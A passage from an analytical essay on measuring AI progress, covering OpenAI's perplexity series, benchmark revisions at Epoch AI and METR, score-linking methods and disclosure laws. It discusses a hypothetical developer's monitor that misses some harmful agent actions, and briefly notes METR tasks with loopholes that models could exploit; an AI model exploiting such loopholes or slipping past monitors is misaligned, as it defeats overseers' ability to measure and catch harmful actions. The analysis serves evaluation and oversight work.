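Here p is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after reading all the tokens before it. If the model gives the four tokens of a short line of code probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4, their product is 0.04. The log-perplexity is −ln(0.04)/4, or about 0.80, compared with 0 for a perfect predictor. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens each time.

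The table gives OpenAI's approximate values. The middle column converts them into the typical probability assigned to the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
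| Later models | Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further capabilities that OpenAI can't yet name |

The test data come from OpenAI's internal codebase. Pachocki chose them because OpenAI relies on them most to judge its pretraining, which is a good reason to publish that series instead of a more flattering one. But outsiders can't download the code or the base models. The choice of data also limits the range of models, because how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what they trained on.

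OpenAI lists four weaknesses in perplexity as a shared metric:

1. Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
2. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
3. It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
4. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

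The last weakness makes it hard to judge the size of an improvement. If the lowest achievable score on OpenAI's code is 0.6, a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error. If the lowest achievable score is 0.3, the same drop removes a fifth.

Leaving out later training is a serious problem for anyone who wants one number for AI progress. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Someone who followed only perplexity would have concluded that OpenAI had almost stopped making progress while it was developing its reasoning models. Perplexity then fell steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

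Different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also make scores misleading. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 700 (the sum of −ln p over the whole file). If one model's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 900, the first model scores 0.70 per token and the second scores 0.78, which looks worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that developers might report bits per byte, which is the total loss converted to bits and divided by the file's size in bytes. If the file is 3,500 bytes long, both models score about 0.29.

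Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible in the special case where two companies use the same tokenizer. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, which Suleyman described as in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside company can therefore run OpenAI's test on its own model, but this doesn't verify the scores that OpenAI reported for itself. Anthropic had not published equivalent scores. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may be one reason, since the company had recently gone public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. He also quotes Nathan Calvin, who suspects, without inside knowledge, that METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic contains such scores.

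Here too, the trend is more informative than the level. An outsider can learn almost nothing from a score of 0.76 on private code, because they don't know how predictable the code is. But if OpenAI keeps the data and method fixed, a lower score for a newer base model shows that it predicts that code better. Mowshowitz says he cares most at first about the trend within one family of models, so he is willing to wait for comparisons between companies.

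It is less clear whether OpenAI did keep everything fixed. It changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics were unsure whether the series corrects for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually splits text into fewer tokens, which raises the loss per token. Without a correction, the series would probably understate progress around that time. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admitted having only a small amount of held-out data. OpenAI could settle much of this by retesting its old models, reporting bits per byte and adding an uncertainty interval.

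Perplexity is a calculation, so two people with the same model, text and tokenizer should get nearly the same answer, but its connection to danger is uncertain. Anthropic's index is much closer to what the public wants to know, which is how much of the research is done by AI, but two people could easily get different answers from the same Slack messages.

### Which caveats reached the press

Mint, Campbell and Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* all explained what "leads" meant and said that Claude was not fully autonomous. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, did neither. None of the four mentioned that Anthropic had used its own models to make the ratings, which may be the most important caveat for deciding how far to trust the 26%.

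News reports also changed some of the wording. Ghaffary described the work as "driven by" Claude, and Yeni Şafak described Claude as "directing" it, which sounds like setting priorities, but AL4 means that Claude does most of a task after a person asks for it. Yeni Şafak, relaying the Washington Post, also wrote that the model can complete "most tasks", while the definition refers to most of a task. Ghaffary reported that Claude led 26% of the work and also collaborated on about 90%. The larger figure includes the smaller one, so the two don't add up to 116%.

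News coverage preserved OpenAI's caveats better. Mint's *Explained* reproduced all four weaknesses almost word for word. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) summarised all four and told readers that the idea came from one company and that the post gave no sign that others had agreed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* kept the problems with comparing companies and with progress after pretraining. But it also reported that models "began consistently resolving" long-standing mathematics problems at a score of around 0.76. Pachocki had claimed groundbreaking results but had not said that they were consistent.

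Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* even included the footnote about the causes of the steep fall in 2026. Without it, a reader could take the curve as proof that AI was already speeding up its own development. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'dan yapay zekanın gelişimine ortak sınır önerisi*, from Turkey's public broadcaster, mentioned none of the four weaknesses.

These few articles cover two different metrics, so they can't prove why journalists repeated some caveats and not others. OpenAI's list probably helped, since a journalist could copy it without looking for the weaknesses. The caveat about who rated Anthropic's work was also harder to fit into the story, because it concerns how the company got the number. A developer could include such a caveat in the number's name, as in "Claude leads 26% of the work, as rated by Claude", so that it would be difficult to report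 the number without it.

### Attaching limits to a first figure

OpenAI published its first figures with a proposal for using them. It wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers would agree beforehand on a concrete milestone for this, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

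The case for moving quickly depends on how new capabilities appear. According to Pachocki, nobody could have predicted which abilities would emerge at which scores, and OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. A developer can measure perplexity during pretraining and stop before anyone has discovered what the model can do. Existing benchmarks may saturate by then. Pachocki also thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If developers spend two years validating the metric, their models may reach 0.70 before they have agreed how to respond.

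Limits based on perplexity also have an advantage over limits on computing power, which developers can get around by using that power more efficiently. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, called perplexity a much better direction than compute alone, but wasn't sure it was exactly the right metric. His colleague Ajeya Cotra thought it was a natural basis for limits.

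Another reason not to choose a number now is that new capabilities are unpredictable. If we don't know what will appear between 0.76 and 0.70, we can't tell whether 0.72 is safe or too cautious. Perplexity and mathematical ability both improved, but Mowshowitz points out that this doesn't prove one caused the other, since nearly everything about these models improves over time.

A limit could also miss the danger. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's would probably have let through most of what OpenAI achieved with reasoning models. OpenAI's "other measurements" could cover this, but then tests of finished models would have to catch much of the danger. Once a score can stop a training run, a developer also has a reason to make that score look worse than it is. It could choose less predictable test data, use a tokenizer that produces fewer tokens, or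 move some of its training to a later stage. A limit of 0.70 for everyone would be nearly meaningless until developers use the same test data and the same unit, such as bits per byte.

Developers could attach a smaller consequence to these scores now. Each could commit to running its full set of dangerous-capability tests whenever a base model scores 0.03 lower, on the developer's own fixed data, than the last model it tested fully. OpenAI would have to run the full set twice as its score fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The rule relies only on the trend within one company, which is the most trustworthy part of the series, and a false alarm would lead to a round of testing instead of a halt in development. An outside evaluator would still need to check that the data and tokenizer stayed the same. In its post, OpenAI also asks developers to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models before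 first using those models. Developers can start working on that agreement without a common perplexity score.

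## Keeping results comparable when the evaluation changes

The invented developer has already changed its evaluation once. It first told the public that the monitor missed "fewer than one in five" of model A's harmful actions. After writing harder scenarios, it published a miss rate of 24%. Both statements could describe the same monitor, but a reader who compares them will probably conclude that the monitor got worse.

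AI evaluators change their tests often, because they find mistakes, run out of hard tasks or replace their software. How much this damages a published trend depends on what they change.

### What each kind of change does to a trend

| Kind of change | Likely effect on a published trend | How to keep the series usable |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected tasks | Scores jump, usually upwards, and most for strong models | Regrade old answers, or rerun old models on the corrected tasks |
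| Harder tasks | Scores fall although no model has become worse | Test some of the same models on both versions |
| New scoring rule | Scores move in either direction, by different amounts for different models | Rescore the stored results |
| New harness or budget | Scores usually rise if the new set-up gives models more help | Keep one fixed set-up for the trend and report the best set-up separately |
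| New weighting | A combined score moves although no individual result has | Recalculate old scores with the new weights |
| Retirement after saturation | The series ends | Run the last models on the successor before stopping |

A new scoring rule is usually the easiest change to handle. If the developer decides that a late flag should count as a miss, it can rescore every earlier model from its logs. A new harness requires running those models again, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn them.

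The choice of harness can also matter more than the choice of model. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. On the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for it. Astra got 62.7% on the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare developers, and 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. A chart that joined another model's standard score to Astra's 99.9% would overstate Astra's improvement, because part of it came from the software around the model.

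When a combined score changes, readers may not be able to tell why. Artificial Analysis, a company that merges several evaluations into one Intelligence Index, scored Astra at 61 on one version of the index and 53 on the next. A change in weights alone can cause such a drop. Suppose an index gives equal weight to two tests, and a model scores 90 on one and 40 on the other, for an index score of 65. If the publisher raises the second test's weight to three-quarters, the index score falls to 52.5 even though both test results stay the same. Replacing one of the tests can have a similar effect. Astra's 53 is comparable only with other models' scores on the same version.

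When a developer stops using a benchmark, readers can lose the means to compare its new results with its old ones. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Other developers can still report both, but anyone following OpenAI's coding results has had to change benchmarks twice. They can link results across the benchmarks only if some models have scores on more than one of them, obtained under similar conditions.

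### FrontierMath and its faulty problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI runs the evaluation, and its page for the original version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, includes a dated log of changes.

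In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, because models were increasingly running out, and reran a selection of strong recent ones. In January 2026, it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had stored. The other was in the problem itself, so it reran that problem on every model that had scored above 10%. This tilts the comparison slightly towards strong models, because weaker ones had no chance to gain the point. The choice was still reasonable, since one problem is worth only about two percentage points and a weak model would rarely solve it.

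On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised corrected scores after people had checked the flags. A month later, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher.

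| Model | Tier 4, version 1 | Tier 4, version 2 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 20% | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 32% | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 72.5% | 37 |

These pairs are only roughly matched. The first two version 1 scores, from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, predate the January corrections. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives the corresponding version 2 scores but does not state how much reasoning the models could do. The GPT-5.5 figures come from *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, which took the second figure from another organisation's leaderboard.

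Repairing a problem helps only the models that can solve it, so the strongest model gained the most. The gap between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5 grew from 22 points to more than 50. Repairs can therefore make the trend much steeper without changing the rankings.

The errors may also have made progress appear to level off. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported scores on Tiers 1 to 3 of 47.6% for GPT-5.4, 50.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro, 51.7% for GPT-5.5 and 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro. Version 2 corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in those tiers. If correct answers to all 128 would have been marked wrong, the highest possible score was about 57%, and the models were already close to it. Digital Applied puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% on the corrected problems.

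Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise on Tier 4 to the corrections. That is probably right, but the corrections don't seem to explain all of it. GPT-5.5 originally scored 35.4%, solving 17 of 48 unpublished problems. Version 2 removed seven Tier 4 problems and corrected 12, leaving 41 unpublished ones. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 of those problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have scored 29 out of 41, or 71%, which is below its reported 72.5%. At least a little of the rise therefore seems to have come from chance, different settings or a different way of counting failed runs. Someone would have to run GPT-5.5 on both versions under identical conditions to separate these causes.

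### Two revisions of METR's time horizon

METR ran more of these comparisons when it replaced the first version of its time horizon measure with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. As METR explains, it changed two things at once. It added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total from 170 to 228, and updated another 53. The tasks it removed or updated generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that models could exploit. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, an open-source framework from UK AISI.

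| Model | 50% time horizon, version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 131 days on the new version, compared with 165 days on the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

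The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval, but METR cautions that this is weak reassurance. The interval allows for the variation that would come from an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were already in the old one, some of them since updated. A change within that interval could still be larger than chance would produce with so many shared tasks.

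The essay *METR Time Horizons* treated the revision mainly as news about AI. It said the most relevant news for people following AI was that METR's estimates of progress had become much faster, and it put the current rate at about tenfold a year, which is a doubling roughly every 110 days. METR's old version had already given a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, and the new version shortened this to 89. Most of the speed-up compared with METR's long-run figure of seven months was therefore visible before the revision.

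The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days on either version. But METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so it used their old values in both trend lines, which were therefore bound to agree to some extent. It retested 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to their harness, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

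METR ran three models on all four combinations of the old and new tasks and software to separate the effects of the two changes. The table gives o3's time horizon in minutes.

| Software | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Vivaria | 94 | 116 |
| Inspect | 78 | 119 |

If METR had compared only the old set-up (94) with the new one (119), it couldn't have told which change was responsible for the increase. The four results suggest it was the tasks, because o3's time horizon rose with the new tasks under either software. Moving to Inspect lowered it on the old tasks and barely changed it on the new ones. The intervals around these estimates are wide, but a developer that must change two parts of an evaluation at once could copy this design with a few models.

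The second revision corrected a mistake in the analysis. METR explains that the procedure for fitting each model's success curve included a penalty for steep curves. Such penalties are commonly used to avoid fitting noise, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the procedure overestimated its time horizon. It tended to underestimate the time horizons of weak models.

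METR fixed this on 3 March 2026, and recent models' 50% time horizons fell by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours, which Aigazine had reported as a record, to just under 12. METR had added the model only 11 days earlier, according to the update log on its time horizon page. Because the mistake was in the analysis, METR could recalculate every model's time horizon from existing results.

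### How often to change

Within five weeks, one revision had raised recent models' time horizons and another had lowered them. More changes were already likely. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

All of these changes were reasonable, but frequent change can keep a metric permanently provisional. If an evaluator needs results from four model releases before it can call a metric established, and it replaces the tasks after every third release, the metric will never qualify. Each new version also has to pass the advancement test again. Readers learn that a figure published this quarter may be discarded by the next, and some will stop paying attention.

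Keeping a faulty evaluation unchanged can be worse than changing it. If Epoch AI had kept the original FrontierMath, its results would have stayed consistent, but more than a third of the problems would have been faulty. The results would also have become less informative as models improved, because a growing share of the models' remaining failures would have been correct answers marked wrong. Consistent methods preserve a trend only if the errors affect weak and strong models in the same way.

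A possible improvement doesn't always justify a revision. METR tried several other curves and tested how well each predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A curve with one slope shared by all models did better than the standard method, which gives each model its own slope. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% time horizon by up to 35%. METR published these results as a test of how much its choices mattered and kept its standard method for the headline figure. That seems right while nobody knows which alternative is best, because readers get the information without having to learn another official number.

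An evaluator could immediately correct errors that affect a decision and save other improvements for a scheduled revision, perhaps once a year. It should also decide beforehand which changes send the metric back to an earlier stage, as Medicare's managers do with insurers' ratings. The monitor's developer wants to detect a 10-point rise in the miss rate, so the metric should become provisional again if a revision changes any retested model's result by nearly that much. If no result changes by more than a point, the series can continue with a note.

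### Linking an old scale to a new one

An overlap run tests the same models on the old and new versions of an evaluation. The evaluator can then use those results to estimate what other models would have scored on a version they weren't tested on, which is called linking.

Suppose an evaluator replaces an old test with a harder one, and tests models P and Q on both versions but model R only on the new one.

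| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 18% |
| Q | 50% | 30% |
| R | Not tested | 39% |

The simplest way to place R on the old scale is by ratio. Q's old score was 50/30 times its new one, and P's was 40/18 times.

- Through Q: 39 × 50/30 = 65%
- Through P: 39 × 40/18 ≈ 87%

Ratios work badly with percentage scores, which can't exceed 100%. If R had scored 50% on the new test, linking through P would have given it 111% on the old one.

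Linking on log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) avoids this. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a score of 75% means odds of 3. The method assumes that changing the test shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, which multiplies every model's odds by the same number. On the new test, R's odds are 0.39/0.61, or about 0.639.

- Through Q: the odds are 0.30/0.70 ≈ 0.429 on the new test and 0.50/0.50 = 1 on the old one, so the multiplier is 2.33. R's old odds would be 0.639 × 2.33 ≈ 1.49, and 1.49/2.49 ≈ 60%.
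- Through P: the odds are 0.18/0.82 ≈ 0.220 on the new test and 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.667 on the old one, so the multiplier is 3.04. R's old odds would be 0.639 × 3.04 ≈ 1.94, and 1.94/2.94 ≈ 66%.

The four estimates range from 60% to 87%, even though they all use the same actual result for R. R's lead over Q on the old scale could be 10 points or 37, depending on the method and the model used for the link. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model above 70% on the old test, R would need them under only one of the four estimates, and the developer could avoid them by choosing any of the others.

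The log-odds estimates are closer together, but both could still be wrong. The two multipliers differ because the harder test lowered P's score more than Q's. R is stronger than both, so its score may have dropped even less than Q's, which would put its old score below 60%. A line through P and Q can account for this. From P to Q, log-odds rise by 0.67 on the new test and by 0.41 on the old one, a ratio of 0.61. R is 0.40 above Q on the new test, so it should be about 0.24 above Q on the old one, which gives it a score of 56%, lower than all four earlier estimates.

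With only two models in the overlap run, nobody can check whether the line is correct, and chance adds further uncertainty. If each test had 200 tasks and all results were independent, the 95% interval for the 60% estimate would be roughly 48% to 71%, even if the log-odds method were exactly right. Repeating the overlap run with more models would help, especially if some were as strong as R. Otherwise the evaluator is extending the link beyond the models it has tested, and the newest and strongest models usually matter most.

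For R, the evaluator should publish 39% as the result, give the linked values only as a range, and explain the methods behind them. The easiest solution is to run R on the old test as well, provided that scores on that test still differ between strong models.

### Bridge studies in schools

School testing faced the same problem decades ago. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know, found a surprisingly sharp fall in reading scores in 1986. It had reused many questions from 1984 but changed the test booklets, including the order of the questions and the time allowed.

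To find the cause, NAEP ran an experiment called a bridge study in 1988, randomly giving some pupils the 1984 booklets and others the 1986 booklets. Random assignment should make the groups equally able on average, so a large difference in their scores must come from the test. Beaton and Zwick (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, found that the changes in the test explained much of the apparent decline. NAEP also had some pupils take paper tests in 2017, when it was moving its main reading and mathematics assessments to tablets.

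Comparing two versions of a test is in one way easier with AI models than with pupils. A pupil who takes both versions may get tired or remember the questions, which is why NAEP compares separate groups. An evaluator can give the same model both versions, starting afresh each time, so it doesn't need two equally able groups. METR's comparison of Vivaria and Inspect was essentially a small bridge study.

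But NAEP can draw thousands of pupils at random from the population it wants to describe. An AI evaluator has perhaps a dozen suitable models, and can't sample from the models that companies will build next year. Those models may have a different mix of strengths, so a link that worked for earlier models could fail. Companies also withdraw old models. METR ran two older models on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them, but only with the old software. An evaluator planning a revision should find out which models will soon be withdrawn and test them first.

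### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

An evaluator with results from many tests can link them all at once using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. A pupil who answers three hard questions correctly can then get a higher ability estimate than one who answers three easy ones.

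Epoch AI applies the idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, the index that Anthropic adapted to track its own models. The basic formula resembles METR's success curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the available scores. Models can skip some benchmarks, as long as enough models take more than one.

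Suppose earlier results show that an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a hard one a difficulty of 3, and that a is 1 for both. A model that scores 73% on the easy benchmark has a capability of about 2. A newer model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 3. The formula predicts it would score about 88% on the easy one. The evaluator can put both models on one scale even though they took different tests, and can stop using the easy benchmark once it saturates.

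If we apply this formula to P, Q and R and let each test have its own value of a, it gives R 56% on the old test, the same as the line through P and Q did. Linking on log-odds through a single model is the special case in which a is the same for both tests. A large index has the advantage of many more results for estimating these values.

The scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. The index puts o1 at 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval of 142.6 to 147.3. Those intervals overlap, so the index can't clearly separate the two models. The interval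 for o3 starts at 145.3, above the end of o1-mini's at 138.0, so those two can be separated.

The index combines many abilities into one number. If it includes many mathematics benchmarks, a company could raise its models' scores by improving them only in mathematics, and readers might wrongly assume the models had improved at everything. Faulty benchmarks also remain a problem. Epoch AI could treat the corrected FrontierMath as a new benchmark with its own difficulty, and the formula would link it to the old one through models tested on both. But if an index mixed old scores for some models with corrected scores for others under one name, the models with corrected scores would look better than they were. Each new result can also shift the estimates for older models, so even this index needs dated versions.

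### A revision procedure

The monitor's developer can build a procedure from these cases, starting with version numbers. A new whole number, such as 3.0, would mean that results are not directly comparable with earlier ones, while a new decimal would mean that they still are. Without such a rule, version numbers may not show which changes matter most. Epoch AI labelled its tenfold increase in the token budget as version 1.1.0, and an upgrade of its evaluation software, which probably mattered much less, as 1.1.2. Readers could tell the difference only from the log.

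The change log should therefore give the reason for each change and its effect on models the developer has already tested. The monitor's log might look like this:

| Version | Change | Reason | Effect on model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, October 2026 | First 150 scenarios | First test | Published in words only: "fewer than one in five" missed |
| 2.0, March 2027 | 300 harder scenarios, 100 of them by outsiders | An outside evaluator's actions got through much more often | 24%, not comparable with version 1.0 |
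| 2.1, May 2027 | Three grading errors corrected | The grader had marked caught actions as missed | 24% becomes 23% |
| 3.0, September 2027 | Late flags count as misses | The harm had already happened when the flag arrived | 23% becomes 30%, rescored from logs |

Without the stated reason, an outsider who saw only the new figure in the last row couldn't tell whether the monitor had deteriorated or the developer had made its scoring stricter. The reverse case is more worrying, because a developer could relax its scoring and present the lower miss rate as progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found a similar problem in companies' plans for managing severe risks. When companies published no change log, readers couldn't tell whether the companies had adapted their commitments or weakened them. That finding is about frameworks, but readers of evaluations would face the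 same uncertainty without a change log.

The developer should also recalculate past values where it can, and leave the original values visible. Someone who cited 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February should be able to find out that METR later corrected the figure to 12 hours. METR's website lets readers switch between versions 1.0 and 1.1, and METR publishes the data behind both. If a correction will take weeks, the developer should warn readers immediately, as Epoch AI did a month before it had new scores.

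For a major revision, the developer should report results on both versions for a fixed period, such as the next two model releases. It could then check its link between the two scales against results from several models, including new ones. The period needs an end date, since Britain's statisticians found that running two labour surveys for years strained both. Running both versions of an AI evaluation mostly takes extra computing time and grading, which a developer should be able to manage for two releases.

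No link between versions is defensible when the old version measured something different, when no model can take both versions, or when reasonable methods disagree by more than the change readers care about. The developer should then leave a gap in the chart and not draw a line or calculate a rate of change across it. The monitor needs such a gap between versions 1.0 and 2.0 because the first scenarios were too easy.

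The developer could still continue a small part of the series by keeping the outside evaluator's original 40 actions secret and running them unchanged with every new model, alongside its other tests. This would give it one measurement that is comparable across revisions. With only 40 actions, the margin of error is about 15 points, so this measurement could reveal only a large change.

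## Writing a staged reporting rule that cannot be used to delay

The developer in the example voluntarily set its own deadlines, invited an outside evaluator and kept a change log. A less willing company could publish only written descriptions of its monitor for years, saying each time that the figure was not yet reliable, and current laws would do little to stop it.

### What current rules require

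Europe has the most demanding rules on evaluation results. Companies can show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act by following the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) or by other means. Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

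A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must give the AI Office every evaluation result that is relevant to understanding a model's systemic risks. It must also explain the tasks, scoring and set-up, and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It cannot leave out a result because the metric is immature, and it can redact the report only where national security law requires it. But it has to give the public only "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

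The Code also includes a short staged procedure. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can release a model and send the full report up to 15 business days later. It must send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but that report doesn't have to include the evaluation results. The regulator may therefore have a description without the figures for about three weeks.

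California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these developers, when they release a model, to publish "summaries" of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't define "summary", so a paragraph without figures may be enough. A developer must justify any redactions, but it doesn't need to redact a figure it left out of the summary.

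For the monitor in the example, the law probably requires even less. That monitor watches agents on the developer's own computers, and developers report risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidential summaries, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one change to the bill removed these assessments from public disclosure. The developer could probably comply without anyone outside the government seeing its 24% miss rate.

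New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's amendments of March 2026 brought its law closer to California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they set and assess their risk thresholds. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, which might let it add reporting stages.

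Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits. In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had published a summary without judging whether its test was any good.

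| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Evaluation results for the public | Does it allow staging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting duties already in force | High-level descriptions, where necessary | Expressly, for up to 15 business days; it also gives the regulator more than the public |
| California SB 53 | In force | Summaries | By silence |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | By silence, though state rules could add stages |
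| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Summaries, plus published audit findings | By silence |

None of the American laws sets a deadline for moving from a description to a figure, so a developer can choose whether to go beyond the first stage.

### Proposals for reporting on automated research

Two proposals cover how far AI companies have automated their own research, a subject these laws barely touch. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It lists 14 indicators and marks which would be especially valuable and which especially easy to collect. Three are marked as both: whether models can complete tasks that take people a long time, how fast AI research is progressing, and what researchers inside the companies think is happening.

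Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers of disclosure, with detailed and sensitive information for the government and more general reporting for the public. They don't assign each indicator to a tier. Participants disagreed about what should be public and whether the law should require it.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, builds on that work and wants companies to publish much more. It asks for metrics on general AI capabilities, on the capabilities needed for AI research, and on companies' own use of AI in research. The last group includes how often people review work delegated to AI and how companies divide their computing power, which Chan and colleagues would have companies report confidentially. The Institute also wants companies to publish how they manage the risks, what incidents occur, and the documents describing how they want their models to behave.

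However, the Institute would leave reporting of the metrics voluntary. It recommends laws only on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour. It thinks commercial concerns are manageable because leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the industry-level technical metrics already. If that is right, publication would do companies little commercial harm, but they may still withhold figures that make them look bad.

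### What companies disclose voluntarily

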